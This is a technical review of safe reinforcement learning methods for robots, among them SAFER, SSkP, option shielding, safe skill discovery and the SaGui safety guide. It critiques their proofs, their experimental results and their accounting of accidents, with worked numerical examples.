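The appendix covers the first term but leaves out the last, the Jacobian term, which corrects for stretching in PARROT's formula. An action can have a low likelihood because its latent vector is far from zero or because the decoder stretches the space around that vector. In the second case, the latent vector can be anywhere, including at zero.

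Imagine an obstacle in the middle of the road. Any angle within 3° of straight ahead hits it, and the recorded drivers go around it on the left and on the right equally often. One decoder that fits this pattern is

$$a = 300z \;\;\text{for } |z| \le 0.01, \qquad a = \pm\big(3 + 2(|z| - 0.01)\big) \;\;\text{beyond that},$$

with the sign of $z$ deciding the side. The decoder stretches a thin slice of latent space across all the dangerous angles, so they have a very low likelihood. An angle of 5° is about 90 times as likely as driving straight ahead, and every safe angle out to 9° is more likely than any unsafe one. Yet driving straight into the obstacle corresponds to $z = 0$, and every range around zero contains it.

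Clipping makes this car more likely to hit the obstacle. Without it, 0.8% of random draws lead to a collision, compared with 1.2% at $\eta = 1$, 10% at $\eta = 0.1$ and 100% at $\eta = 0.01$. Training harder against the unsafe examples would make the central slice of colliding draws thinner but leave it in the centre.

SAFER partly addresses this problem in two ways. If the recent states show that the car is already moving left, the safety variable can set the decoder to pass on the left, which removes the gap in the middle. If the dataset contains enough collisions, the fitting procedure might also reveal the problem, because the unsafe share would rise as the range shrank. But the proof does not show that a safe range exists, so the evidence for SAFER's range has to come from experiments.

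In one experiment, Slack and colleagues fitted ranges for tolerances of 0%, 15%, 30% and 45%, sampled random actions from the clipped prior, and measured the unsafe share in each episode. They describe the ranges as well calibrated, meaning the unsafe share stayed under the tolerance. This is useful evidence about random draws, but the experiment didn't test a policy that has learned to favour one part of the range.

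### Results on the grasping tasks

There are 40 Operation tasks, each with its own object and box. Slack and colleagues recorded a million steps of trajectories, which they say came from all 40 tasks, and chose six of the more complex tasks for evaluation. If so, the skill prior had already learned from the evaluation tasks, although each agent started them afresh. Keeping those six tasks out of the recordings would have been a stronger test of transfer.

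The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the number of steps, out of 50,000 per agent, on which the arm touched the box. It then shows the average success rates.

| Task | Violations, no prior | Violations, PARROT | Violations, SAFER | Success, PARROT | Success, SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,045 ± 236 | 6,332 ± 3,026 | 610 ± 184 | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 876 ± 117 | 307 ± 291 | 51 ± 61 | 12.8% | 87.4% |
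| 3 | 1,055 ± 216 | 13 ± 21 | 10 ± 14 | 25.7% | 89.3% |
| 4 | 2,736 ± 147 | 541 ± 461 | 455 ± 470 | 16.1% | 28.1% |
| 5 | 2,188 ± 405 | 2,414 ± 314 | 1,707 ± 292 | 33.9% | 54.4% |
| 6 | 756 ± 293 | 932 ± 844 | 7 ± 9 | 6.3% | 83.3% |

SAFER had the lowest average number of violations and the highest success rate on every task. Its averages total 2,840 violations, 73% fewer than PARROT's 10,539, but about three quarters of the difference comes from task 1. On tasks 3 and 4, the gap in violations between SAFER and PARROT is far smaller than the variation between runs, so those tasks are weak evidence of which is safer. The improvement in success rate is more consistent. Slack and colleagues suggest that discouraging unsafe actions also narrows the search to more useful ones.

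On task 1, PARROT caused three times as many violations as learning from scratch and never succeeded. The agents without a prior succeeded at most 2.3% of the time on any task. An arm that moves almost at random may touch the box less often because it rarely reaches inside. Violations per step therefore make an agent look safer than it is when it makes no progress, and the comparison with PARROT is more informative.

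The results also show that a 15% tolerance is weak. It would permit 7,500 violations in 50,000 steps, and every method that Slack and colleagues tested averaged fewer, including the one with no prior knowledge. SAFER's rate was between 0.01% and 3.4%, so an engineer can learn very little from the tolerance about how many accidents to expect.

Several variants help show which parts of SAFER matter. The variant with the safety variable but no unsafe examples averaged more violations than PARROT on five of the six tasks, and averaged 5,056 on task 4. The variant with unsafe examples but no safety variable never exceeded a 10% success rate on tasks 2 and 5, the only two tested. Slack and colleagues report that the full method succeeded at least 60% of the time on both tasks, but their results table gives 54.4% for task 5.

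Another variant took 90% of its actions from SAFER's prior and the rest from an agent learning with raw actions. It caused between 2,240 and 6,203 violations per task, more than learning from scratch did on any of the six tasks. The raw actions may have caused some of these, but the result suggests that sampling from a prior trained on unsafe examples isn't enough. Much of SAFER's advantage may come from the clipped range or from what the policy learns. The published comparison does not test PARROT with a clipped range, which would help to separate these effects.

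Slack and colleagues also don't include any constrained reinforcement learning method in their comparison. They explain that such methods need a safety signal during training, which their setting doesn't assume. But the simulator did produce that signal, so they could have run a constrained agent as a reference point, with or without the skill prior.

There appears to be no independent replication of these results. The 2024 survey *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* lists the Operation tasks as SAFER's only evaluation. The training pseudocode also infers the safety variable for unsafe examples from the window belonging to the safe ones. This may be a misprint, but anyone reimplementing the method would have to resolve the inconsistency.

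### Where the unsafe examples come from

SAFER needs many examples labelled unsafe, whether by a person or automatically. Slack and colleagues advise against running an unsafe policy in the real world to collect them. They recommend the method where such data already exist or where a simulator can produce them, as in their own experiments. Even a company with thousands of hours of ordinary driving data may have almost no collisions to learn from.

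Later work gives further reasons to include unsafe examples. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) fits a policy to safe data alone, but acknowledges that the policy is not strictly safe because it can still lead to states outside the data. *V-OCBF* (2025) notes that existing methods for safe offline reinforcement learning often struggle when unsafe transitions are rare or missing.

A filter can sometimes learn from far fewer labels than one per step. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) trains a filter on 200 trajectories, each with a single label for whether its total cost was over budget. Applying each label to all thousand states in its trajectory gives about 200,000 roughly labelled states. When trained on only about 2,000 of these, the filter did nearly as well, with the unsafe share of the data it selected rising from 29% to 35%. Using exact costs instead of yes-or-no labels did not help.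 The paper attributes this to the benchmark tasks, where a few features of the state clearly separate safe from unsafe trajectories. Safe and unsafe images of an arm inside a box may be harder to separate, and a selection that is 29% unsafe is a poor set of "safe" examples for SAFER.

Other methods use unsafe examples without pushing down their likelihood. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses collisions only to lower the estimated value of the actions that led to them, and keeps collisions out of the data that the policy imitates, which avoids SAFER's unbounded term. *Learning Safe Flow Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (2026) proposes a safeguard for policies that generate actions by flow matching, a technique related to diffusion. It needs a source of yes-or-no feedback on whether a motion is feasible. *COLLIE*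 (2026) adds labels to skill discovery, where an agent develops skills through its own exploration. With regions labelled good or bad, simulated robots learned skills that kept to the safe areas, while methods without labels often entered the hazards.

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) is the closest successor to SAFER's overall design, but it replaces safety labels with preferences. Lin and Brown assume a crowd of users who want different things, such as different speeds, but all want to avoid the same hazards. Each label records which of two short trajectories a user prefers. An encoder infers a latent vector from one user's comparisons, and a low-level policy learns to behave as that user would like. For a new task, Lin and Brown freeze the low-level policy and train a high-level policy to choose among the latent vectors using the task reward alone.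 They penalise vectors that are unlikely under the prior instead of clipping them, which discourages unusual skills but still allows them.

Across six simulated tasks, the method's two versions averaged 3% and 2% of the cost of an agent trained only on the task reward (the paper's text gives 1% to 2%). Their normalised rewards were 0.93 and 0.92, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is a method with access to the true safety signal. Protection was weaker on the Reach task, where the relative cost was 17% for one version and 7% for the other. These main results describe finished policies trained on a fixed dataset, so they do not show how many accidents the method would cause while learning in the target task.

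Like SAFER's proof, the safety guarantee assumes perfect training, in this case of the low-level policies. But Lin and Brown also bound the number of violations for imperfect policies, and this bound grows as the policies get further from optimal.

Learning from preferences still requires unsafe behaviour in the data. Lin and Brown built their dataset partly from agents trained without any safety signal. They generated the preferences from a formula that included a safety penalty, rather than collecting them from people. Real users make mistakes and may disagree about what is dangerous. When Lin and Brown flipped some of the labels at random, the skills became less safe but the task reward hardly changed, so an engineer who watched only task performance would not notice the problem.

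## Predicting the risk of a skill before it is carried out

Lin and Brown's method, like SAFER, builds safety into the skills themselves. Another approach leaves the skills unchanged and estimates how dangerous each one is just before the robot carries it out. *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) takes this approach with a method called Safe Skill Planning (SSkP). SSkP uses SPiRL's encoder, decoder and skill prior, and adds a risk predictor. This network estimates $P(c=1 \mid s,z)$, the probability that carrying out skill $z$ in state $s$ leads to a violation. A skill lasts ten steps and its decoder doesn't observe the state again along the way, so the prediction has to cover all ten.

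### Learning risk from recordings with few accidents

Zhang and Guo label a pair of state and skill as unsafe if the recorded robot had a violation within the next ten steps. They treat the remaining pairs as unlabelled rather than safe, because a robot that stumbled and happened to recover was still in danger, as was one that fell on the eleventh step.

Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier from data of this kind. "Positive" refers to the class with confirmed examples, which here means the unsafe pairs. If $D_p$ is the set of unsafe pairs and $D_u$ the unlabelled set, the predictor minimises

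$$\lambda L_1(D_p) + \max\big(0,\; L_0(D_u) - \lambda L_0(D_p)\big).$$

$L_1(D)$ is the average of $-\log P(c=1 \mid s,z)$ over a set $D$ of pairs $(s,z)$, and it is small when the predictor assigns those pairs a high risk. $L_0(D)$ is the average of $-\log(1 - P(c=1 \mid s,z))$ over $D$, and it is small when the predictor assigns them a low risk. The weight $\lambda$ is the estimated share of pairs that are really unsafe.

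The second term estimates the loss on safe pairs without any confirmed safe examples. Treating the whole unlabelled set as safe would penalise the predictor for classifying the unsafe pairs in it as unsafe. Subtracting $\lambda L_0(D_p)$ cancels this penalty if the unlabelled unsafe pairs resemble the confirmed ones.

Suppose that 20 recorded pairs came before a fall and 1,000 did not, and that the robot was leaning steeply in 8 of the 20 and 40 of the 1,000. An ordinary classifier that treats the 1,000 as safe would put the risk of a steep lean at 8 in 48, or 17%. Training with the positive-unlabelled loss and $\lambda = 0.05$ instead treats 50 of the 1,000 pairs as unsafe and assigns a steep lean to 20 of those, the same 40% share as in the pairs recorded before a fall. The estimated risk is then 20 in 40, or 50%, which corrects for the small number of recorded accidents.

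The $\max$ comes from Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*. Without it, a flexible network can memorise the few confirmed examples and make the subtracted term grow without limit, much like the term that caused SAFER's training to diverge. They trained a network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 100 labelled and 59,900 unlabelled examples. The version without the $\max$ overfitted badly, while the version with it had a lower loss on new digits than a classifier trained on 150 fully labelled examples.

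It is less clear how much this loss helps SSkP, which uses the predictions only to rank skills. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, an ordinary classifier would produce the same ranking, because under either loss a pair's predicted risk rises with how common the pair is among confirmed accidents relative to unlabelled pairs. Any benefit must therefore come from better training on limited data, but Zhang and Guo don't compare the two losses.

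The method also departs from Kiryo and colleagues' assumption that the unlabelled examples come from the whole population. Zhang and Guo move every pair that came shortly before a fall into the unsafe set, so the dangerous pairs that remain unlabelled are mostly near misses and may look different from the confirmed ones. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) addresses the related problem of hidden positives that are hard to separate from the negatives.

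Another problem is that the predictor is trained on skills the robot did not carry out. A trajectory that ends in a fall leaves too few actions to encode as a skill, so Zhang and Guo draw a skill from the skill prior for every recorded state. If a leaning robot stepped forward and fell, the draw might be a step backwards, and this pair would train the predictor to treat stepping backwards as unsafe.

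Once the state is known, the drawn skill does not help predict whether the recorded robot fell. The demonstrations can therefore teach the predictor which states are dangerous, but not which skill is safer in a given state. The predictor has to learn that in the target task, where the robot carries out the chosen skill. Even there, only one of the ten pairs from each uninterrupted ten-step skill contains the skill the robot used, and the other nine contain new draws from the prior. This limits the protection the predictor can offer in the first episodes, when prior knowledge matters most.

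### Searching for a safer skill

Before each skill, SSkP runs a search known as the cross-entropy method:

1. Start from the bell curve over skills that the current policy gives for this state.
2. Draw 512 skills and predict the risk of each.
3. Keep the 64 with the lowest risk, and fit a new bell curve to their mean and variance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been six rounds, then draw one skill from the last curve and carry it out.

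In a scaled-down example, a hopping robot's skills each have a single component, which is higher for longer hops. The robot's policy gives a distribution over skills with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The search draws five skills and keeps two.

| Skill $z$ | Predicted risk | Reward if carried out | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.60 | 9 | no |
| 1.5 | 0.30 | 8 | no |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 7 | no |
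| 0.2 | 0.05 | 3 | yes |
| −0.6 | 0.08 | 1 | yes |

The next curve uses the mean and standard deviation of the two kept skills, −0.2 and 0.4, so about 95% of the next draws will fall between −1.0 and 0.6. The search is now unlikely to draw a skill near 0.9, even though the skill at 0.9 would have earned more than twice the reward of the one at 0.2, with a risk seven percentage points higher.

The search does not use reward, which affects the choice of skill only through the policy that sets the starting curve. The policy learns from the reward that the chosen skills bring, and SPiRL's KL penalty keeps it close to the skill prior. There is no separate penalty for violations, but the first violation ends the episode, so a robot that falls gets no further reward in that episode.

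If the predicted risk falls steadily along one component, six rounds of keeping the best eighth move the mean by about 2.9 of the policy's standard deviations and shrink the spread to less than 1% of its original size. SAFER clips its latent actions to a fixed range, but this search has no such limit, so it may settle on skills that the predictor has rarely been trained on, where a low predicted risk could be an error.

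### Results on four simulated robots

Zhang and Guo tested SSkP on four simulated robots that had to move without falling. A violation occurred when Ant or Hopper toppled over, or when the head of Cheetah or Humanoid hit the ground. They trained each method five times, for a million steps each time.

The experiments compared SSkP with three other methods. Recovery RL hands control to a separate recovery policy when it predicts danger. SMBPO learns a model of the environment and penalises behaviour that the model predicts will become unsafe. CPQ trains a policy on the demonstrations first and penalises unsafe actions.

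The main score is the average reward per step divided by the total number of violations during training, multiplied by 1,000. Higher scores are better, and the figures after ± show the spread between runs.

| Method | Ant | Cheetah | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSkP | 23.5 ± 16.0 | 173.7 ± 28.7 | 8.9 ± 1.9 | 0.72 ± 0.34 |
| Recovery RL | 13.1 ± 13.2 | 146.3 ± 22.0 | 7.1 ± 1.9 | 0.71 ± 0.24 |
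| SMBPO | 28.7 ± 16.7 | 147.0 ± 37.6 | 5.7 ± 1.2 | 0.69 ± 0.10 |
| CPQ | 11.8 ± 2.2 | 92.3 ± 44.7 | 6.2 ± 0.7 | 0.38 ± 0.05 |

SSkP has the highest average on three robots, but the spreads are wide. If the spreads are standard deviations, its lead over the next-best method is less than twice the standard error on each of the three, and on Humanoid the lead is negligible. A preprint with the same title, Zhang and Guo (2025), gives the same sixteen averages to two decimal places but attributes them to three runs instead of five. Two more runs would almost certainly have changed some of the averages, so one of the run counts is probably wrong.

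The ratio also doesn't show whether a method scores well because it is safe or because it earns a high reward. An agent that earns 4 per step and falls 200 times gets the same score, 20, as one that earns 1 per step and falls 50 times. SMBPO has the best score on Ant, yet Zhang and Guo describe it as unable to learn a good policy there. They say the same of CPQ on all four robots, but CPQ still outscores SMBPO on Hopper because it rarely falls.

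Zhang and Guo also plot reward and violations separately. They describe SSkP's violations on Cheetah, Hopper and Humanoid as comparable to those of the second-best of the other methods, excluding CPQ. On Hopper and Humanoid, then, SSkP's advantage is mainly higher reward, and the evidence that it prevents more accidents than the other methods is weak.

There is better evidence that the risk predictor contributes something. When Zhang and Guo removed the predictor and the search on Ant and Hopper, leaving a policy that chose skills directly, performance declined substantially. A version that drew one batch of skills and took the one with the lowest predicted risk did better than this policy but worse than the full search. Predicted risk also decreased from round to round on all four robots. This confirms that the search finds skills with low predicted risk, but the same decrease could appear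 if the predictions were wrong. Comparing predicted risks with how often the robot then fell would be a more direct test.

The method needs many demonstrations. With a tenth as many, the score fell from 23.5 to 10.1 on Ant and from 8.9 to 4.9 on Hopper, below every other method in the table. The skills and the predictor both come from this data, so the experiment doesn't show which of them the reduction harmed more.

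Zhang and Guo tested SSkP in the same environments where its demonstrations were recorded, so the results do not show whether it can transfer safe behaviour to a new task. The 100,000 steps of demonstrations came from an SMBPO agent that had trained there for ten million steps, ten times as long as any method in the comparison, and the score does not count that agent's falls. The experiment shows that recordings can help a robot relearn a known task, but a new task might require skills that nobody recorded or make a familiar skill dangerous.

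### Scoring behaviours with known safety rules

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, also score a whole behaviour before the agent carries it out, but they get the safety signal from written rules. Their agent moves through a simulated city using four hand-written behaviours, or options, each of which takes it to the next intersection in one direction. A logic program gives the probability that each single step is safe. A critic then learns the probability that the entire option $o$ is safe:

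$$P(\text{safe} \mid s,o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_t P(\text{safe} \mid s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Small risks add up over an option. If each of ten steps is 99% safe, the whole option is about 90% safe. The critic learns from options that the agent has carried out, which avoids SSkP's problem with mismatched skills.

The agent multiplies its policy's probability for each option by the option's estimated safety, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the policy gives a short route a probability of 0.8 and a detour 0.2, and their estimated safety is 0.1 and 0.9, the new probabilities are 0.31 and 0.69. This keeps some of the policy's preference for reward, whereas SSkP's search can override it completely, but the agent would still take the unsafe short route almost a third of the time.

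On the larger of two maps, pedestrians blocked the shortest route during school hours and one zone was always off limits. An agent with a pretrained critic had almost no violations. When the critic learned alongside the policy, the agent had 87% fewer violations than one with the same options and no safety method, and 83% fewer than one with a Lagrange multiplier. These are averages over ten runs. Ascari and colleagues assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors.

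An option's safety doesn't depend on the agent's destination, so the same critic could in principle be reused for a new goal on the same map. The experiments kept the start and goal fixed, so they did not test this.

### Discovering skills under safety constraints

SSkP gets its skills from recordings of someone else's behaviour. In skill discovery, which *COLLIE* also uses, an agent has no task and usually earns a reward for making its skills as different as possible. Entering a hazard zone is different from avoiding it, so this reward can encourage dangerous skills.

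Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, add a second reward learned from people's preferences between pairs of trajectories. Unlike Zhang and Guo, they tested the skills on a new task. A simulated agent in a round room with four hazard zones had to reach random goals, using its skills in place of ordinary actions. The agent received a reward only at the goal and had no information about safety.

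| Skills learned with | Goals reached | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity reward only | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| Diversity and preference rewards | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| Preference reward first, then diversity | 68.9% | 3.9 |

The combined reward cut the cost by 44% while reaching almost as many goals. Putting preferences first made the skills even safer, but they covered less of the room and could not reach many goals. This is direct evidence that safer skills can help with a new goal, though the hazards were in the same places as during skill discovery.

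The method also needs a lot of feedback. Hussonnois and colleagues simulated most of the preferences with a formula, and with only 40 comparisons, the skills were no better aligned than those learned without any. In a separate test, they made 1,400 judgements themselves in about an hour and got similar but noisier results.

A physical robot that discovers skills by itself needs protection from the start. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025) presents URSA, which learned a range of walking skills from five hours of data on a real four-legged robot. The engineers define a set of safe states, such as an upright posture, and a safety critic predicts the future cost of each skill. When the multiplier on cost reaches its maximum of 1, it switches off the rewards for walking well and for performing the intended skill. The robot adds only behaviour from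 safe states to its collection of skills.

Grillotti and colleagues then disabled some of the robot's joints and had it search the collection for a skill that still worked. URSA did better than the alternatives in three of five damage scenarios on the real robot. These results measure walking performance, not how many falls the constraint prevented.

A stricter approach checks every action within a skill. In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025), each agent solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find an action that satisfies its safety constraints. The constraints use control barrier functions, which limit how quickly a system can approach the edge of a safe region. The paper proves that a skill is safe as long as its actions satisfy these constraints, but the guarantee depends on the accuracy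 of the description of the safe region and the model of how the system moves.

Skill discovery can also supply the examples of accidents that demonstrations lack. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) describes training varied skills without a task reward and running them from random starting states. Trajectories that violate the constraints are kept as unsafe examples. A risk predictor like SSkP's could learn from these examples which skill caused each accident, but the accidents would have to happen in a simulator.

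## Training a guide before the task is known

Skill discovery prepares a collection of behaviours before the agent has a task, whereas SaGui, short for "safe guide", prepares one complete policy that can control the robot by itself. Yang and colleagues train this guide in a laboratory or simulator that produces a cost signal but no reward, because the task is not yet known. Accidents are acceptable there, but they matter in the target task, where the guide shares control with a student that learns to reach the new goal.

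### What the guide learns to do

A robot with a cost limit and no reward could simply stand still. It would be safe, but a student would learn almost nothing from it. Yang and colleagues therefore train the guide to act unpredictably and to keep moving:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r^\delta_t + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d .$$

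The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how random the policy's actions are, and the fixed weight $\alpha$ sets how much this counts. The auxiliary reward $r^\delta_t$ is the expected distance between the current state and the next one, which in the experiments is how far the robot moves in one step. Yang and colleagues solve the problem with SAC-Lagrangian, so the guide can break the limit many times before its training ends.

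Yang and colleagues also trained a guide on entropy alone, which was safe but explored only a small part of the floor. Random actions tend to cancel out. Suppose a robot in a corridor moves one metre forwards or backwards at each step. Choosing each direction with equal probability gives the highest possible entropy, 0.69 nats, but after 100 steps the robot is typically only 10 metres from its start. If it kept its direction nine times out of ten, the entropy would fall to 0.33 nats and the typical distance would rise to 29 metres.

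*Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) also reports that maximising the entropy of actions works badly for cooperating agents under strict safety requirements.

The auxiliary reward is only a rough remedy, because both corridor robots move one metre per step and would receive the same amount from it. It can still help a robot with momentum, which has to keep pushing in one direction to pick up speed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the reward does not explicitly promote exploration, but found that it enlarged the area the guide covered. In their simplest layout, students also needed fewer interactions to learn a good policy with this guide than with the one trained on entropy alone.

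### The transfer theorem

The guide has never observed a goal, so it needs a way to act in a task that has one. A mapping $\Xi$ converts each target state into a source state. In the experiments, it deletes the sensor reading for the goal and keeps the readings for everything related to safety. The guide then chooses its action from $\pi(a \mid \Xi(s))$. Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that is safe in the source task is also safe in the target task under three premises:

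1. Both tasks have the same set of actions.
2. The source task's cost limit is no higher than the target task's, so $d_{\text{source}} \le d_{\text{target}}$.
3. The mapping merges two target states only if they have the same expected future cost. If $\Xi(s) = \Xi(s')$, then $Q^c_\pi(s,a) = Q^c_\pi(s',a)$ for every action $a$ and every target policy $\pi$.

The first and third premises imply that the guide has the same expected future cost in both tasks. To prove this, Yang and colleagues imagine a robot that takes $T$ steps in the source task and then continues in the target task. They show by induction that the expected cost is the same for every $T$. The second premise completes the argument:

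$$\text{cost in target} = \text{cost in source} \le d_{\text{source}} \le d_{\text{target}} .$$

The proof also defines each source state's costs and transition probabilities as weighted averages over the target states that map to it. A real laboratory has to reproduce these averages, so errors in simulated physics can break the guarantee even if the three listed premises hold.

In the wheeled robot example, suppose both tasks have one hazard on the floor and a limit of 5 unsafe steps per episode. The guide observes its own position and the hazard's, but not the goal's. In the laboratory, it passes the hazard 20 times per episode and clips it on one pass in ten, for two steps each time, so it averages $20 \times 0.1 \times 2 = 4$ unsafe steps. In the target task, the goal may be in the north or south corner. The guide receives the same input either way, so it chooses its actions with the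 same probabilities and still averages 4 unsafe steps, which is within the limit.

The same example shows that the third premise is stronger than it needs to be. Suppose a student drives straight towards its goal. It crosses the hazard if the goal is directly beyond it, but not if the goal is on the near side. The two states differ only in the goal's position, so the mapping merges them, yet this student's expected cost differs between them. The premise covers every target policy, so it fails here. The proof only uses the premise for policies that ignore the goal, and the guide is one of these. The theorem therefore still holds for the guide if the premise is limited to such policies, but the theorem gives no guarantee for the student.

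The last step of the proof also requires the guide's expected cost to be within the limit from every state and after every action, which is stronger than the usual definition of safety. A guide with an average cost of 4 from the start of an episode might have an expected cost of 7 when it is about to roll into a hazard. If safety is defined by the average from the start, the result still follows as long as both tasks have the same distribution of starting positions. But that average does not cover a guide that takes over from a student partway through an episode, possibly in a dangerous state.

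### When the mapping leaves out a hazard

Suppose the target floor also has a patch of hot metal. The laboratory had none, and the guide's sensors do not detect it. If the guide spends 3% of a 1,000-step episode on the patch, it adds 30 unsafe steps to its usual 4, for a total of 34 against a limit of 5.

The actions and limits still match, but the third premise fails even for a policy that ignores the goal. A state with the patch directly ahead maps to the same source state as one with the patch across the room, so the guide receives the same input for both, although moving straight ahead is unsafe only in the first. Because SaGui freezes the guide after the source task, the guide makes the same mistake in every episode.

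The auxiliary reward can make this worse, because the wide coverage that makes a guide useful to the student also exposes it to more hazards that were absent from the laboratory. A guide that stays near its starting point and spends only 0.1% of its time on the patch would add one unsafe step, for a total of 5.

The outcome can be better if the hazard is present in the laboratory but the robot's sensors can't detect it. Suppose the patch is in one spot in half of the training episodes and in another spot in the rest. The guide then learns that each spot has an average cost of 0.5 per step, and it can avoid both. Avoiding both is more cautious than necessary, but the guide has learned about the danger. Engineers should therefore include likely hazards in the laboratory even if the robot can't observe them.

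The goal can also affect safety. If the task is to carry a heavy box, the load may lengthen the robot's braking distance, and a mapping that deletes the box would then merge states with different risks. A practical check is whether each action has the same immediate cost in all the merged states and leads to the same source states with the same probabilities. If so, the mapping preserves the expected safety cost of any policy that acts only on the mapped state.

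In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman describe this kind of mapping as one of five types and propose a way to choose which features to keep. Their algorithm examines several source tasks and keeps every feature that matters in at least one of them. They warn that it may miss features if there are few source tasks or the target task is unusual. For the same reason, it would miss a hazard that appears in none of the source tasks. Their guarantees concern reward, so an engineer would have to apply the method to cost.

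A mismatch between the limits is easier to detect. Yang and colleagues used limits of 5, 8 and 25 in their three layouts. A guide that averages 20 unsafe steps would be safe under the limit of 25 but unsafe in a target task with a limit of 5, however good the mapping.

Yang and colleagues used source and target tasks that had the same hazards and simulated physics and differed only in the goal. The mapping between the tasks was therefore sound by design, and the experiments do not show how a guide performs when the mapping is wrong. They acknowledge that the source task may provide no useful safety information if the costs change.

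### Counting the guide's own accidents

Yang and colleagues leave the guide's training out of their evaluation because, they argue, the number of training samples it needs becomes negligible as the number of later tasks grows. This argument can be extended to accidents.

Suppose that the guide has $V$ unsafe steps during its training, and that each does a fraction $w$ of the harm of an unsafe step in the target task. Let $v_{\text{scratch}}$ and $v_{\text{guided}}$ be the unsafe steps per target task without and with the guide. The guide prevents more harm than it causes if the number of tasks $N$ satisfies

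$$N > \frac{wV}{v_{\text{scratch}} - v_{\text{guided}}} .$$

For example, suppose a guide takes 20,000 unsafe steps during training and reduces the unsafe steps in each target task from 2,500 to 500. If accidents in training are as harmful as those in the target task ($w = 1$), the guide is worthwhile only if it is used for more than ten tasks. In a padded laboratory with $w = 0.1$, it must be used for more than one task. In a simulator, where $w$ is close to zero, it is worthwhile from the first task.

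On hardware, the argument depends on having enough later tasks with the same robot and hazards, because a new hazard may require a new guide. It also assumes that harm can be averaged over those tasks, but they cannot make up for an injury to someone in the laboratory. Some real robots are trained without a task reward, such as Grillotti and colleagues' four-legged robot, and every fall during that training should be counted.

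Yang and colleagues did not test how many different tasks one guide can serve, since each layout had a single type of target task. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) provides some evidence that safety knowledge can be reused. It transfers a learned representation of safety from a simulated button-pressing task to a goal-reaching task. Even with the representation frozen, the agent learned faster and satisfied the constraint sooner than an agent without it. This evidence comes from only one pair of tasks and concerns a representation rather than a guide.

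Checking the guide takes further trials after training. *SPoRt* (2025), which adapts an existing safe policy to a new task, suggests training that policy in a simulator or with a safety harness and then validating it in the real environment. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of episodes contain a violation, an engineer would need about 300 consecutive episodes without a violation. Any accident during these trials happens in the real environment, before the target task has begun.

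A more complete account would report the accidents from every phase. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) does this for an agent that explores without a reward, using the total

$$C(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max\big(0,\; c(s_h^k) - \tau\big),$$

where $K$ is the number of episodes, $H$ the number of steps in each and $\tau$ the limit at every step. Only the excess over the limit counts, so a cautious episode cannot cancel out a dangerous one. The same measure could be applied to a guide's training.

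### Safer exploration without a task, 2025 and 2026

Some newer methods try to make the exploration itself safe. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent with several objectives, such as efficiency and low energy use, whose owner has not yet decided how to weigh them. The agent explores once, collecting data that can later be used to compute a policy for any weighting. Unlike SaGui's guide, this agent observes a reward for each objective while it explores.

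The agent starts with a policy that it knows to be strictly within the cost limit, such as a cautious rule-based driving controller. It uses pessimistic estimates of cost to decide what else it can safely try. Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs has zero violation, meaning that its expected cost is within the limit. Individual steps can still be unsafe. If the agent has no safe policy to start from, the total excess over the limit stays below a constant, however long it explores.

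This leaves few accidents uncounted, but someone still has to supply the safe starting policy. The guarantees also apply only to finite sets of states and actions. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) has similar restrictions. It splits constrained learning into an exploration phase without a reward and a later planning phase. Yang and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks and continuous tasks, but without such guarantees for exploration.

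Other work improves on SaGui's rough auxiliary reward for movement by measuring coverage directly. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, maximise the entropy of the states and actions the agent visits, subject to a constraint. For example, a robot that divides its time evenly between ten places has a state entropy of 2.30 nats, compared with 0.69 for one that divides it evenly between two. *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate* (2020) had already trained exploration policies to maximise state entropy, but without safety limits.

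Wolf and colleagues add a penalty that grows with the square of the excess over the limit. In a grid world, 97% of their policies from the last 1,000 rounds of training were within 0.1 of satisfying the constraint. An algorithm that adjusts a multiplier kept crossing the limit, and 65% of its policies came that close. The results were similar on a task where a cart has to swing up a pole without leaving a set range.

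Their theoretical guarantee covers the final policy but not the policies produced during training, which suits a guide that trains where accidents are acceptable. The guarantee can require a lot of data, since halving the permitted error multiplies the bound on the number of trajectories by about 64. The experiments stop at the exploring policy, so they do not show whether a student would learn faster from it.

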